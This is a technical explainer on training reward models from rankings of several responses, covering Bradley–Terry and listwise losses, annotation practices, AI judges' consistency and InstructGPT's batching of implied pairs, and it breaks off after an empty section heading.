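# Training reward models on rankings of several responses: pairwise splitting, Plackett–Luce and other listwise losses

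## What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers of language models need reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, though most people can recognise one. A network that imitates people's judgements can score far more responses than people could read.

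Most of the verdicts a reward model learns from are comparisons. A person, or an AI system standing in for one, picks the best of two or more responses to the same prompt or ranks them all. There is a standard way to train on a comparison of two responses, but there are several ways to train on a ranking of four or nine, and they can produce different reward models from the same data.

### Where the reward model sits

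Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference judgments and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and covers qualities that can't be checked automatically, such as tone.

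Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a small linear layer that maps the network's internal state at the last token of the response to a single number. They then train the network's weights so that these numbers agree with people's judgments.

### Why comparisons and not grades

If annotators graded each response from 1 to 7, different people would use the scale differently, and one person's use of it could drift over an afternoon. Grades would still be simpler to train on than comparisons, because training would be ordinary regression, and each grade would give more detail than "better" or "worse".

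Much of today's practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips a second or two long. They asked for choices mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested both formats without human noise, fitting the reward model either to comparisons or to each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that regression was difficult. Neither format was consistently better on Atari.

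*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports an experiment on whether people make fewer errors when they compare items than when they score them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people typed in numbers, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the distance between two cities, and others only picked the larger of two. The researchers then converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparison was faster and had fewer errors on all seven tasks. Its error rate was 17% against 46% for city distances, and 29% against 31% for rating advertising taglines, where "error" can only mean disagreement between people.

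This is a little odd, because sorting the numbers produces a ranking, so they should contain all the information in a comparison. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people do not compare two things by grading each one and subtracting the grades.

Experts have the same difficulty with scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings, five specialists to each category of painting, once with marks from 1 to 5 and once in pairs. The average mark ranged from 2.30 for the harshest expert to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of marks at the two extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 is perfect), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the marks. That gap somewhat overstates the advantage of comparisons, because each expert's ranking pooled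 hundreds of them. But the experts also agreed more often on individual pairs when they compared them directly. All five agreed on 42.4% of those pairs, against 28.7% of the same pairs when the order was inferred from their marks.

The evidence is messier for chatbot answers than for paintings. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and direct choices for the same language-model responses. The order implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice in 58% of comparisons for human annotators and 59.4% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The disagreement is less serious than these figures suggest, because they include every case in which one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and because the disagreements tended to involve responses of similar quality. Still, developers cannot swap one format for the other and expect the same labels. The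 human raters also gave a large share of responses the top score of 7, so their ratings cannot distinguish between those responses.

The case for comparisons applies mainly to human annotators. When the annotator is an AI model, comparing responses can be less reliable than scoring each one alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs for which an AI judge had already picked a winner, rewrote the loser to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The judge reversed its verdict in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses and in about 9% when it scored each alone. The judges were open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, well behind current ones, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

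### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To train on comparisons, developers need a rule that connects two scores to the chance that a person prefers one response to the other. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength $p$ and assumes that A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. For example, an item three times as strong as another beats it three times in four.

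A network can output any number, negative ones included, so practitioners write the strength as the exponential of the score, $p = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two scores enters. Christiano and colleagues liken the arrangement to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

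Training then means finding the weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product of all those probabilities into a sum, and a change of sign turns the sum into something to minimise. Each comparison contributes

$$L=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}}).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

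Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A about 82% of the time. If the annotator prefers A, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the annotator prefers B, the gap from winner to loser is −1.5 and the loss is about 1.70. If the scores were equal, the loss would be about 0.69 either way.

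The derivative of the loss with respect to the winner's score is $-(1-\sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}}))$, and the derivative with respect to the loser's score is the same with the opposite sign. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 if the annotator chose A and 0.82 if the annotator chose B. A pair that the model already separates correctly by 5 points has a loss of 0.007 and barely changes the scores.

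When two responses' rewards differ by 5, the model predicts that annotators will prefer the lower-scoring one less than 1% of the time. Annotators make mistakes more often than that, because they sometimes misread or click the wrong button even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, but the plain loss does not account for them.

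### What comparisons leave undetermined

Now add 100 to both scores in the example. The new scores, 102.0 and 100.5, still differ by 1.5, so the predicted probability and the loss stay exactly as they were. The same holds for any amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ alone:

$$\big(r(x,A)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,B)+c(x)\big)=r(x,A)-r(x,B).$$

Comparisons cannot determine the offset $c(x)$, however many are collected, and it may differ from one prompt to the next. Shah and colleagues point out that comparisons determine the scores of a set of items, up to one common shift, only if chains of comparisons connect them all. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects responses to different prompts. A network that scores every prompt with the same weights will end up with some offset for each, but the loss would be the same with any other offset.

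Scaling the scores does change the predicted probabilities. Doubling them widens the gap from 1.5 to 3 and raises the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95, so the data constrain how far apart the scores of two responses to the same prompt should be.

A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. An annotator who picks the less bad of two wrong answers produces the same kind of label as one who picks the better of two excellent answers, so the loss gives a reward model no reason to score the excellent answers above the wrong ones. This is mostly harmless for reinforcement learning. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates two lemmas from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023). By these lemmas, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, because the difference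 shifts the reward of every response to a prompt equally. The first lemma covers whole rankings as well as pairs under the standard Plackett–Luce model, so collecting longer rankings does not remove the ambiguity. Developers choose whatever zero point is convenient. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, normalised the rewards to an average of zero.

### From a pair to a ranking

Comparing items two at a time is slow. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours in total on marks and about 108 on comparisons, mostly because 50 paintings make 1,225 possible pairs and each panel judged 612 of them. Each comparison also gives at most one bit of information, as Shah and colleagues note, while a mark out of 100 can take a hundred values. In their analysis, the error shrinks at the same rate for both formats as judgments accumulate, and comparisons give a lower error only when they are sufficiently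 less noisy than marks.

Ranking several responses at once is the obvious economy. An annotator reads $K$ responses to one prompt and puts them in order from best to worst, which is called a K-wise comparison. The best response beats the other $K-1$, the second beats the $K-2$ below it, and so on down, which gives

$$(K-1)+(K-2)+\dots+1=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

implied pairs. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These are the two ends of the range that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

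The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry less information than 36 separate comparisons, partly because some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third pair adds no information. Thirty-six independent yes-or-no answers have about 69 billion possible combinations, but nine responses can be ordered in only 362,880 ways. The ranking can therefore carry at most about 18.5 bits, compared with up to 36 bits for the separate answers. For four responses, the figures are 4.6 and 6 bits. People who judge pairs separately sometimes contradict themselves, which a ranking cannot record. In Zhao and colleagues' data, between 0.1% and 4.5% of triples were contradictory, depending on the expert.

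The pairs also share mistakes, because they all reflect one person's tastes and reading of one prompt on one occasion. If that person misses a factual error in one of nine responses and ranks that response first when it belongs last, all eight pairs that contain it are wrong. Eight separate annotators would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. Ouyang and colleagues call the comparisons within one ranking task "very correlated".

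There are three main ways to turn a ranking into a loss. Pairwise splitting replaces the ranking with its implied pairs and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each. The Plackett–Luce loss assigns a probability to the whole order, as if the annotator had repeatedly picked the best of the remaining responses. With two responses, it reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *Direct Preference Optimization* notes. Other listwise losses, which are also computed on all the responses in a ranking jointly, come from search-engine ranking, where engineers had long needed to train systems to order lists of documents.

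Before comparing how much a reward model learns from the same rankings under each loss, developers have to decide whether longer rankings are worth collecting. An annotator who ranks nine responses to one prompt could instead compare four pairs, each on a different prompt, with slightly less reading. The ranking implies 36 pairs instead of 4, but all 36 concern a single prompt, and sorting nine texts takes more thought than choosing between two.

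## How rankings of several responses are collected

Each ranking enters the loss as a prompt, a list of responses and an order over them, sometimes with ties. In some datasets, a person or an AI model sorts the responses. In others, each response receives a separate score, and a program sorts the responses by score.

### What a longer list saves

An annotator has to read and understand the prompt before judging any response to it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) said they showed annotators four options at a time to get more judgments from each reading of the prompt.

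How much reading this saves depends on the length of the prompt. In their summarisation tasks, the articles had up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summaries up to 75. At those limits, two pairs of summaries on two different articles come to 1,300 tokens, while four summaries of one article come to 800, which is 38% less. Chat prompts are often much shorter. Ouyang and colleagues report that half the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training data had 64 tokens or fewer. With a 64-token prompt and 100-token responses, replacing two pairs with one list of four would reduce the reading from 528 tokens to 464, or only 12%. For short prompts, the main advantage of lists is therefore the extra pairs that a ranking implies.

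A language model can also sample many responses to one prompt efficiently, because it processes the prompt once and reuses the result (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024, *LiPO*).

Timings of rankings are hard to find. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings to speed up the work but did not report how long each one took. Bansal and colleagues' budget gives a rough figure for single judgments. They paid $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 pairwise choices. That comes to at most about 33 seconds per judgment, for responses of up to 128 tokens.

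### Picking the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues had workers from the data-labelling company Scale AI read a text with four continuations or summaries and pick the best. The workers did not rank the other three. About 5,000 of these labels were enough for the two tasks on writing style, while the summarisation experiments used up to 60,000.

An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but labelers used the scale inconsistently, as they usually do. They also adjusted their standards as the policy's writing changed. Careless work was hard to catch because, when most scores were 7s and 8s, a worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

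The choices were still noisy. Two labelers picked the same response 38% of the time when looking for the most cheerful continuation and 46% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. Pairs of researchers who had designed the tasks agreed 62% and 61% of the time, respectively, so some of the labelers' disagreement was avoidable.

Agreement alone would not have ensured good labels. The labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, though most of the model's copied whole sentences from the post. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were mainly checking for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

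### InstructGPT's ranking screen

The rankings for InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors, who first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or contained violent content. They then saw all the responses to a prompt together and ranked them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

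The training set had 33,207 prompts with 4 to 9 responses each, which implies roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before removing ties. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, to save money, as Devine (2024) notes in *Are You Sure?*, a paper on inconsistent rankings.

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This looks far better than the 38% and 46% of 2019, but two people choosing between two responses at random already agree half the time. A fairer comparison rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

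$$\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

If the 72.6% refers to pairs without ties, it becomes 0.45. The figures for the 2019 labelers are 0.17 and 0.28, and those for the 2019 researchers are about 0.49 and 0.48. InstructGPT's contractors therefore agreed about as well as the earlier project's researchers, although the tasks were different.

A second group of contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time without having taken the screening test, which compared candidates' rankings with the researchers' own. The test therefore may not explain the agreement within the first group. Ouyang and colleagues give only one agreement figure for each group, covering lists of every length, so their data do not show whether people become less careful as lists grow from four responses to nine.

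### Merging several people's rankings

OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, relied on volunteers. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies and ranked each other's work by dragging two or more replies into order. Producing the replies took substantial effort because people had to write them.

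The guidelines told volunteers to ignore length and to put a reply that admits ignorance below a correct one but above a wrong one. The ranking page also let them mark all the replies as factually incorrect, which the order alone cannot show.

Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings using ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Suppose two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put A above C and B above C, while only two put A above B. The method goes through these majority preferences from the most widely supported to the least, accepting each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. Here none conflict, so the result is A, B, C. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, because one majority may put A above B, another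 B above C, and a third C above A. The method then leaves out the preference with the least support.

A merged ranking should be less noisy than one person's, but it hides how divided the volunteers were. A reply that won by two votes to one gets the same place as one that won unanimously.

### Rankings by AI models

AI judges make it affordable to collect rankings of many responses per prompt. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* describes Nectar, a dataset that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to train the reward model for their Starling chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged seven responses to each of 183,000 prompts, which yields 3.8 million pairs. Nectar has more than five times as many prompts as InstructGPT's training set.

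GPT-4 tends to favour whichever responses come first and second. According to Devine, earlier work used pairwise comparisons in random order to work around this. Devine adapted the idea for a multilingual dataset by shuffling the seven responses and telling GPT-4 to discuss them in a second random order before ranking them.

Even so, the rankings were unstable. Devine had GPT-4 rank the responses to 2,714 prompts five times each, changing only the two random orders. Only 8.4% of top responses and 20.2% of bottom responses kept their place all five times. Guessing would give about 0.04%, so GPT-4 was not guessing. But 8.4% is what one would expect if the favourite had a 61% chance of coming first in each ranking. The equivalent figure for last place is 73%. GPT-4 was apparently better at spotting a bad response than at choosing among good ones, which is a problem for any dataset that records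 only the winner.

Order effects are easy to check for with pairs by asking twice. Bansal and colleagues showed every pair to GPT-3.5-Turbo in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict flipped. This gave ties on 47.1% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for human annotators, and they described the model as hedging. If the model flipped at all often, some of those ties must reflect order bias rather than indecision. Asking twice also doubles the cost. They paid about 1.3 cents per pair, compared with 0.6 cents for a rating.

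Seven responses can appear in 5,040 different orders, too many to check. Shuffling prevents the bias from consistently helping one model's responses, but each ranking still contains an error that depends on the order GPT-4 was given. Devine kept only the prompts with the most consistent rankings. A chatbot trained on the best and worst responses from the most consistent half of the data matched or beat one trained on all of it in five of six languages. Filtering this way requires five times as much judging and discards many prompts whose responses are close in quality.

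These results come from GPT-4 as it was in early 2024, and newer judges may well be more consistent. Dataset builders still take precautions. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, at least five different language models judge each pair. People may be sensitive to order too, and Ziegler and colleagues shuffled the responses when they asked people to compare finished models.

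### Lists made by sorting scores

Some rankings are derived from scores instead of direct comparisons. For *UltraFeedback*, a widely used dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, GPT-4 scored the responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers can then rank the four responses by score.

Liu and colleagues used a model to rank lists of eight responses. They trained it on human choices between two responses, then had it estimate the probability that each of the eight would beat each of the others. They ranked the responses by average probability of winning.

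Sorting ratings into a ranking takes little work, but rankings made this way often disagree with direct choices between responses. In Bansal and colleagues' tables, ratings and direct choices disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, though their introduction swaps the two figures. Most of the disagreement came from ties. Ratings and choices favored opposite responses in only 14.2% of pairs for people and 8.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

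However, among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 50% for coin flips. The human figure is hard to interpret because one group of 13 workers gave the ratings and another group of 13 made the choices, so it includes ordinary disagreement between people. The GPT-3.5-Turbo figure does not have that problem, since the same model gave both the ratings and the choices.

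The choice of format also affected the reward models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses directly with those of an older OpenAI model, the responses selected by the reward model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time, and those selected by the one trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the responses separately, the reward model trained on ratings did slightly better.

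More recent work has also found problems with sorted scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares the preference orders in several datasets with the scores of an independent reward model. It finds frequent disagreement for UltraFeedback and for HelpSteer, where the order comes from average ratings, though the reward model could be the one at fault. Ties are a more basic problem. In Bansal and colleagues' data, 40.8% of pairs were tied when people rated the responses, and 57.4% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. *TaP* uses pairwise judgments, despite their higher cost, because language models that score responses separately often give similar ones the same score.

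### What recent datasets collect

Many recent datasets contain only pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit probabilistic models of choice, though datasets may also contain rankings or ratings. *Omni-Reward* (2025) uses pairs for images, video and audio as well as text. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), a chatbot's own users provide the labels by choosing between two answers to their question. Few users would be likely to read seven answers. However, developers cannot supervise users as they would hired annotators.

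Some projects collect more opinions about each pair instead of longer lists. MultiPref, the dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four annotations for each comparison, from a pool of 227 workers, and records whether each preference was slight or clear. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needs several opinions on each response to estimate how divided people are. In one of its datasets, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and in another, three to five people rated each response separately.

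Repeated judgments are useful because people do not always agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had participants compare two responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated some of their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the questions were unusually personal, but slight preferences were unreliable enough that the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one response much better. A full ranking cannot be filtered this way unless the annotator also records how large the gaps are, because a near-tie between third and fourth place looks the same as a clear win.

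## Splitting a ranking into pairs and batching them

Pairwise splitting lets developers train on rankings with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, without a new model of how people rank. They still have to decide which pairs go into the same training step and how much weight to give each prompt. The best-known answers to both questions come from the InstructGPT paper.

### InstructGPT's procedure

For each training step, Ouyang and colleagues took a batch of 64 prompts, each with its 4 to 9 ranked responses. One step then went as follows:

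1. The reward model scored every response once.
2. The training program formed every pair within each ranking, left out the ties, and computed the Bradley–Terry loss of each pair from the two scores.
3. It averaged the losses within each prompt, and then across prompts.
4. It changed the network's weights once, using the gradient of that average.

For one prompt with $K$ responses and no ties, the loss is

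$$L=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, although the largest policy it trained had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable. Each batch contained between 384 and 2,304 comparisons before ties were removed. Training lasted one epoch, a single pass over the 33,207 prompts, or about 519 steps. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but a second epoch did a lot of harm.

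The loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so Ouyang and colleagues added a constant after training to make responses written by their labelers score 0 on average. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, sets the zero point during training by adding the average squared score to the loss. This term is smallest when the scores for each prompt are centred on zero. It also pulls the scores closer together, an effect that the Bradley–Terry loss counteracts.

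### A worked example

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model currently gives them scores of 2, 0, 1 and −1. The model has B and C the wrong way round. The ranking implies six pairs:

| Pair (winner first) | Score gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 0.127 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.313 |
| A, D | 3 | 0.049 |
| B, C | −1 | 1.313 |
| B, D | 1 | 0.313 |
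| C, D | 2 | 0.127 |

The losses sum to 2.242, and their mean is 0.374. The one misordered pair accounts for 59% of the total.

Response B appears in three pairs, and each contributes to the derivative of the loss with respect to B's score. B lost to A, as the model predicted, so that pair pushes B's score down only slightly, by 0.119. B beat C, an outcome the model gave a low probability, so that pair pushes the score up by 0.731. The win over D adds another 0.269. The net push is 0.881 upwards, or 0.147 after averaging over all six pairs.

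There is a shorter way to get the same number. For any response $i$, the derivative of the summed loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sum}}}{\partial r_i}=\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)-w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the number of responses ranked below $i$. The first term is the number of pairs that the model expects the response to win, and the second is the number it did win. Training raises the score of any response that won more often than the model expected and lowers the score of any that won less often.

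| Response | Score | Expected wins | Actual wins | Derivative of the mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.56 | 3 | −0.073 |
| B | 0 | 1.12 | 2 | −0.147 |
| C | 1 | 1.88 | 1 | +0.147 |
| D | −1 | 0.44 | 0 | +0.073 |

A negative derivative means that raising the score lowers the loss, so training raises the scores of A and B and lowers those of C and D. The derivatives add up to zero because each pair contributes equal and opposite amounts to the derivatives for its two responses. The scores of A and D change even though both responses are already ranked correctly, because the model still assigns probabilities below 1 to the correct outcomes of their comparisons.

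### One pass per response

The last column also explains why grouping saves so much computation. The expensive part of training is running the network on a text, forwards to get the score and backwards to find out how each weight affects it. The pairs themselves only involve subtracting scores and taking logarithms. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\,\nabla_\theta r_i.$$

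Each response therefore needs one forward and one backward pass, however many pairs it belongs to. Its pairs affect the backward pass only through the single number $\partial L/\partial r_i$.

If the program handled each pair separately, it would have to run the network on both responses every time, which makes $K(K-1)$ passes.

| Responses | Pairs | Passes when grouped | Passes when pairs are separate |
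|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 21 | 7 | 42 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 72 |

Grouping the pairs from each ranking reduces the number of passes by a factor of $K-1$, or eight for a ranking of nine responses. Ouyang and colleagues report that separate pairs take $\binom{K}{2}$ passes, or 36 for nine responses, apparently counting the two responses of a pair as one pass. If every prompt in their dataset had nine responses, an epoch would take about 299,000 passes with grouping and 2.4 million without it.

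This argument for grouping follows from arithmetic, so it needs no experiment. For the same reason, the extra pairs in a long ranking require almost no additional compute once the network has scored the responses.

### When a ranking does not fit in memory

Grouping needs more memory. The program can't work out the derivative for A until it has computed the scores of B, C and D, so the simplest implementation keeps the network's intermediate values for all the responses until every score is computed. InstructGPT allowed prompts and responses of up to about 1,000 tokens each. At those limits, a pair takes about 4,000 tokens and a group of nine takes about 18,000.

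Dividing a batch between prompts doesn't change the total gradient, because each prompt's loss depends only on its own responses. Different devices can process different prompts and add up their gradients, as they do in most large training runs. One device can also process a few prompts at a time and update the weights after the whole batch.

Dividing a single ranking across devices is riskier. If one device has A and C, another has B and D, and each computes a loss from only its own scores, the loss includes only the pairs A–C and B–D. In the worked example, the model already orders both of these correctly. The loss omits the pair the model got wrong, B–C, along with three others, so it never compares scores on one device with scores on the other.

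The devices can avoid this by exchanging scores before they compute the loss. This adds only a handful of numbers to the billions of gradient values they already exchange. A developer with a single small device can run the network twice. The first run scores all the responses without storing intermediate values, which is enough to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each score. The second run processes one response at a time and multiplies the gradient of its score by that derivative. A ranking of nine then needs 18 forward passes instead of 9, still far fewer than the 72 needed to process every pair separately, and memory for only one response at a time. The result is the same as long as the network gives the same scores on both runs, so any randomness has to be switched off or repeated exactly.

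*Cheems* uses a dataset of 27,861 prompts with more than five responses each on average. It puts all of a prompt's responses into one batch if they fit and moves any excess to later batches. No response appears twice, but the method accepts the loss of pairs whose responses fall in different batches. Splitting nine responses into five and four, for instance, leaves 10 + 6 = 16 of the 36 pairs. *Cheems* batches this way partly to save computation and partly to avoid the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues had reported. The reward model did very well on the paper's own benchmark, but the paper tested the effects of its data and not of its batching, so it is unclear how much the missing pairs hurt the model.

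### How much each prompt should count

If the program added up the pair losses instead of averaging them within each prompt, a ranking of nine responses would contribute 36 terms and a ranking of four would contribute 6, so the longer ranking would weigh six times as much. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the rankings of nine would supply 86% of the terms, and the reward model would learn mostly from prompts with long rankings. Lambert gives this as the reason for dividing by the number of pairs.

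InstructGPT's published formula places $1/\binom{K}{2}$ in front of an expectation over all the comparisons in the dataset. Read literally, the formula averages over the pairs and then divides by their number again, and it is unclear which $K$ to use when the lists differ in length. The sensible reading, which is also Lambert's, is to average within each prompt and then across prompts.

If an annotator ties two of four responses and the tied pair is dropped, five of the six pairs remain, and the summed loss can be divided by either five or six. Dividing by five gives the prompt full weight, while dividing by six gives it five-sixths. Ouyang and colleagues report that they dropped ties but not which number they divided by. The choice could matter in their data because they encouraged ties. If all the responses are tied, no pairs remain and the program has to skip the prompt.

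Weighting every prompt equally is a reasonable default, but probably not the best use of the data. A ranking of nine responses can carry about four times as much information as a ranking of four (18.5 bits against 4.6), so averaging over pairs likely gives long rankings too little weight and summing gives them too much. One compromise would be to divide each sum by $K-1$, which gives the ranking of nine 2.25 times the weight of the ranking of four. Annotators may get careless towards the end of a long list, which would favour weights closer to equal.

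This matters little when every list has the same length, as in Nectar (seven responses per prompt) and UltraFeedback (four). Dividing every loss by the same constant only rescales the gradient, and common optimisers such as Adam, which InstructGPT used, largely cancel the rescaling.

The way a program packs its data can also give pairs unequal weights. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model for businesses, describes packing several pairs into one long training sequence, with a mask that stops them from influencing each other. If the loss were averaged within each sequence and then across sequences, a pair in a sequence of two would count twice as much as a pair in a sequence of four. Cohere kept the number of texts per sequence as uniform as possible so that the texts would contribute equally.

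### What went wrong with shuffled pairs

A simpler method is to turn all the rankings into pairs, shuffle the pairs together and train on them as if each had come from a separate judgment. Ouyang and colleagues report that a reward model trained this way overfitted within a single pass over the data, learning details of the training comparisons that did not carry over to new ones.

Their explanation is that shuffling the pairs repeats the data. Each response belongs to $K-1$ pairs, which mostly land in different batches, so a response from a ranking of nine can be used in eight separate updates, and the prompt in 36. Their reward models already overfitted when trained for more than one epoch, so repeating texts within an epoch should cause overfitting too.

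For example, suppose response A is the best of nine because it is accurate, but it also contains an unusual phrase. When the network first trains on a comparison that A wins, it can lower the loss by giving more weight to accuracy or to the phrase. The phrase works again each time A reappears, so after eight updates the network may have learned to recognise A instead of learning what makes a response good. If all eight comparisons are grouped in one batch, they contribute to a single update, and the following batches contain other texts on which the phrase doesn't help.

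A shuffled pass probably still causes less overfitting than eight full epochs, since each pair compares A with a different response. However, many of those comparisons follow from others and add little information.

The correlation between pairs does not go away with grouping. A batch of 2,304 comparisons from 64 prompts gives a noisier estimate of the right direction than 2,304 comparisons from different prompts would. If the gradients of $m$ pairs from one ranking have an average correlation of $\rho$ and equal variance, the variance of their mean is

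$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

times the variance of a single pair's gradient. With 36 pairs and a correlation of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the factor is 0.22. The 36 pairs would then steady the gradient about as much as 4.5 independent ones, and the whole batch would be worth about 288 independent comparisons. That is still a good bargain, because the additional pairs are nearly free.

### A missing comparison

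The size of the benefit is unknown. In the March 2022 preprint, Ouyang and colleagues write that grouping gave "much improved validation accuracy and log loss", but they give no figures for the shuffled run. In the main text of the conference version, they mention only computational efficiency, but they repeat the claim about accuracy and log loss in the appendix, again without numbers.

In a separate experiment, they divided the labelers into five groups and used the grouped method to train reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. That is close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another, so grouping the pairs at least did not prevent the reward model from learning. Without the corresponding figure for shuffled pairs,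 we can't tell how much grouping helped.

Another explanation for the failure is the number of training steps, which grouping changes along with the way responses are repeated. InstructGPT's grouped run took about 519 steps. With 64 pairs per batch, a shuffled run over the same data would take between about 3,100 and 18,700 steps, depending on how long the rankings were. With Adam, the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate and little on the size of the gradient, so the shuffled run could move the weights much further in one pass. Ouyang and colleagues do not give the batch size or learning rate of their shuffled run, but if they kept the usual settings, some of the overfitting may have come from too much training.

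This matters because the two methods use the same loss. If the weights stayed fixed while the program went through all 36 pairs, the sum of the pair gradients would equal the gradient of the summed group loss. The methods differ only because the weights change between pairs, and smaller steps reduce the difference. A shuffled run with a much lower learning rate might therefore overfit far less. A 50% change in learning rate made little difference, but that does not settle the question. That result was for the grouped method, and the two methods' step counts could differ by a factor of 36.

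A fair test would put 2,304 pairs in each shuffled batch. If every ranking had nine responses, the shuffled run would take the same 519 steps as the grouped one, and any remaining difference between the two would come from seeing the same texts in several batches. Published figures from such a test are hard to find.

### Indirect evidence from other projects

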